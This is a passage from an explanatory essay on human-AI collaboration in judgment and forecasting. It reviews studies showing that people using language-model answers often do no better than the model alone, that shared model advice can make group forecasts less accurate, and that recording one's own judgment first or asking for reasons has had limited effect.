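A person and a model can do well together without the person ever finding a flaw in the model's reasoning. Bowman and colleagues reported in 2022 that people who chatted with a language model answered difficult questions better than the people or the model did alone. When Recchia and colleagues reanalyzed the data, they found that participants did worse on factual questions if they had more than one exchange with the model. This could mean that people had longer conversations about harder questions. But it also fits a strategy Recchia and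 colleagues describe, in which people answer the questions they know and copy the model on the rest.

That strategy is a sensible form of routing, and the gain from it is real complementarity. But it works only while people know facts that the model lacks, and models keep gaining facts.

Recchia and colleagues therefore ran two experiments on subjects that few participants knew: contract law, the law of evidence, medicine, and an invented language called Lojban. In the first, 192 people answered four questions each, knowing that the model was usually right. They recorded their own answers, questioned the model and then answered again. Their accuracy rose from 55 to 71 percent, but the model alone was 75 percent accurate.

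In the second experiment, 106 freelancers saw GPT-4's answer to each of 48 questions and then searched the web for about 20 minutes per question. Their accuracy afterward was 73 to 74 percent, compared with 75 percent for GPT-4 alone and 73 percent for ten other people who searched without AI. So people working with GPT-4's answers did no better than people or GPT-4 alone. After their research, the participants were more confident in GPT-4's answers, even when those answers were wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favor evidence for what one already believes.

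Expertise doesn't necessarily prevent the problem. In *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) organized 288 researchers into 103 teams to check published social science. Each team had seven hours to reproduce an article's results, find errors in its code or data, and propose further tests. Some teams worked without AI, some used ChatGPT as they liked, and the rest had to let ChatGPT lead and could not read the article or code themselves.

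| | Reproduced the results | Major errors found per team | Minor errors found per team |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 94% | 1.70 | 1.00 |
| People assisted by ChatGPT | 91% | 0.74 | 1.40 |
| ChatGPT leading | 37% | 0.23 | 0.69 |

Teams assisted by ChatGPT found fewer than half as many major errors as teams without AI, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.006). Major errors are the ones that could affect an article's conclusions. Relying on ChatGPT to do the checking may not explain the gap, because the assisted teams that used it more tended to find more errors, though that trend could be due to chance.

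These were the versions of ChatGPT available in 2024, and current systems would probably reproduce far more than 37 percent of the results. They would also find more errors by themselves, but people might then check even less.

### When everyone asks the same model

Advice that makes each person more accurate can make the group's average less accurate. Suppose 100 managers forecast the delay of the same project. Each manager has a typical error of 21 days, the model has a typical error of 14, and all the errors are unrelated. If every manager averages their own forecast with the model's, each manager's typical error falls from 21 days to about 12.6, but the typical error of the group's average rises from 2.1 days to 7.1. The managers' own errors mostly cancel out in the group's average, but half of the model's error remains because every forecast contains it.

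Real managers share mistakes even without a model. If their errors had a correlation of 0.3, the error of the group's average forecast would fall from 11.6 days to 9.1 when everyone used the model. But managers would still tend to rely on the model too much for the good of the group, because the weight on the model that makes an individual forecast most accurate is 69 percent, while the best weight for the group's average is only 41 percent.

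The forecasting experiment offers weak evidence of this effect. Without the Bitcoin question, people with the bad assistant had an average error of 0.47 on the study's scale, compared with 0.67 in the control group, but their group's median forecast had a typical error of 0.28, compared with 0.15 for the control group's. The median forecast of the group with the good assistant was slightly better than the control group's, with a typical error of 0.11. When the Bitcoin question is included, however, the bad assistant's group has the best median of the three, so Schoenegger and colleagues draw no firm conclusion about crowds.

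In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) looked for signs that models had influenced a real crowd. He first gave 568 settled Metaculus questions to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The errors of any two models had an average correlation of 0.77. Some of this was shared luck, because all three were forecasting the same outcomes. The crowd's Brier score of 0.084 is a rough measure of that luck. It is about half the variance of a typical model's errors, so the correlation would have been about 0.5 even if the models had departed from the crowd's forecasts in unrelated ways. The rest of the correlation suggests that the models made some of the same mistakes. They may also have lacked the same news, since each saw only the question and some background.

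Spiro then examined 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. The crowd's forecasts moved toward the models' forecasts, but mostly because both were closer to what eventually happened. After allowing for this, Spiro found no clear evidence that the models had influenced the crowd (p = 0.36).

The test could easily have missed a real influence. It had only a 23 percent chance of detecting an effect as large as the one it estimated. It also compared forecasts from before November 2022 with the first ones after February 1, 2023, which left people little time to adopt ChatGPT. The three models that Spiro used didn't exist then, so nobody could have copied them. Metaculus forecasters were also much more accurate than the models, so they had little reason to copy.

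For forecasts people made before ChatGPT, the crowd's biases across five topics had a correlation of 0.87 with the models' biases. For example, both overestimated the chances of technology events by about 25 percentage points. The correlation was −0.28 for later questions, but with only five topics, neither figure is reliable. The earlier figure is consistent with models having learned some biases from human writing. A manager who asks a model about a new technology may hear a common human mistake repeated and take it as confirmation.

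### Recording your own judgment first

Berger and colleagues report that researchers have tried to prevent both too much and too little trust in AI by having people decide before they see its answer. All seven clinical studies that Campagner and colleagues examined used this procedure, but it doesn't reliably solve the problem. Recchia and colleagues used it in their first experiment, and people still did worse than the model. In one of the radiology designs, radiologists saw the AI's predictions only after reading the cases without them. Agarwal and colleagues found no evidence that the order affected the quality of diagnoses.

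The procedure is still worthwhile because it records both original answers. The firm can use them to measure the error correlation, count how many overrides were right, and apply a fixed rule instead of the manager's final choice. It can also ask a second person to settle disagreements, as in Berger and colleagues' confirmation tree. If the manager sees the model's answer first, the firm never learns what the manager would have said alone.

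Groups can gain more than individuals from recording their forecasts before consulting the model. If all 100 managers do this, the firm can average their forecasts and then add the model's forecast once, with a weight that suits the group.

### Asking for reasons, or asking other models

In theory, the manager could avoid correlation neglect by asking a model for reasons, or for considerations they may have missed, and adjusting only for those they had not already counted. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* makes similar suggestions, including training AI systems to predict what people miss and designing interfaces that separate new information from old.

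Tests of related ideas have had limited success. In the first experiment by Recchia and colleagues, half of the participants read the model's arguments for both possible answers before they questioned it. They were more accurate than the other participants when the model was wrong, but not significantly more accurate overall, and their Brier scores were worse, probably because they had less confidence in a model that was usually right. In the second experiment, half of the freelancers received a list of points to research, written by GPT-4. The list didn't help, and experts thought only about 40 percent of its suggestions were likely to be useful.

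Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations made no significant difference. In the study by Xu and colleagues, showing people the model's two most likely answers with explanations helped mainly where the model was already right. In all of these tests, people saw the model's answers or could ask for them, so the results don't show what would happen if the model gave only considerations, without its answer.

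Asking several models helps only a little because their errors tend to be similar. With an error correlation of 0.77, the average of three equally accurate models has only about 15 percent less error variance than a single model. Spiro cites earlier research in which the correlation between human forecasters was 0.1 to 0.3. Luck can affect the two figures differently if the questions differ, so the true gap may be smaller. Still, giving each manager a different model would probably not restore all the variety that the group loses when its members stop forecasting alone.

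A firm can also divide the work in advance, so that people and the model handle different parts and nobody has to decide whether to follow the model's advice. Only three of the 106 experiments did this. In those three, people and the model together did better on average than the better of the two alone (g = 0.22), but the 95 percent interval ran from −0.42 to 0.87, so dividing the work may have made things worse.
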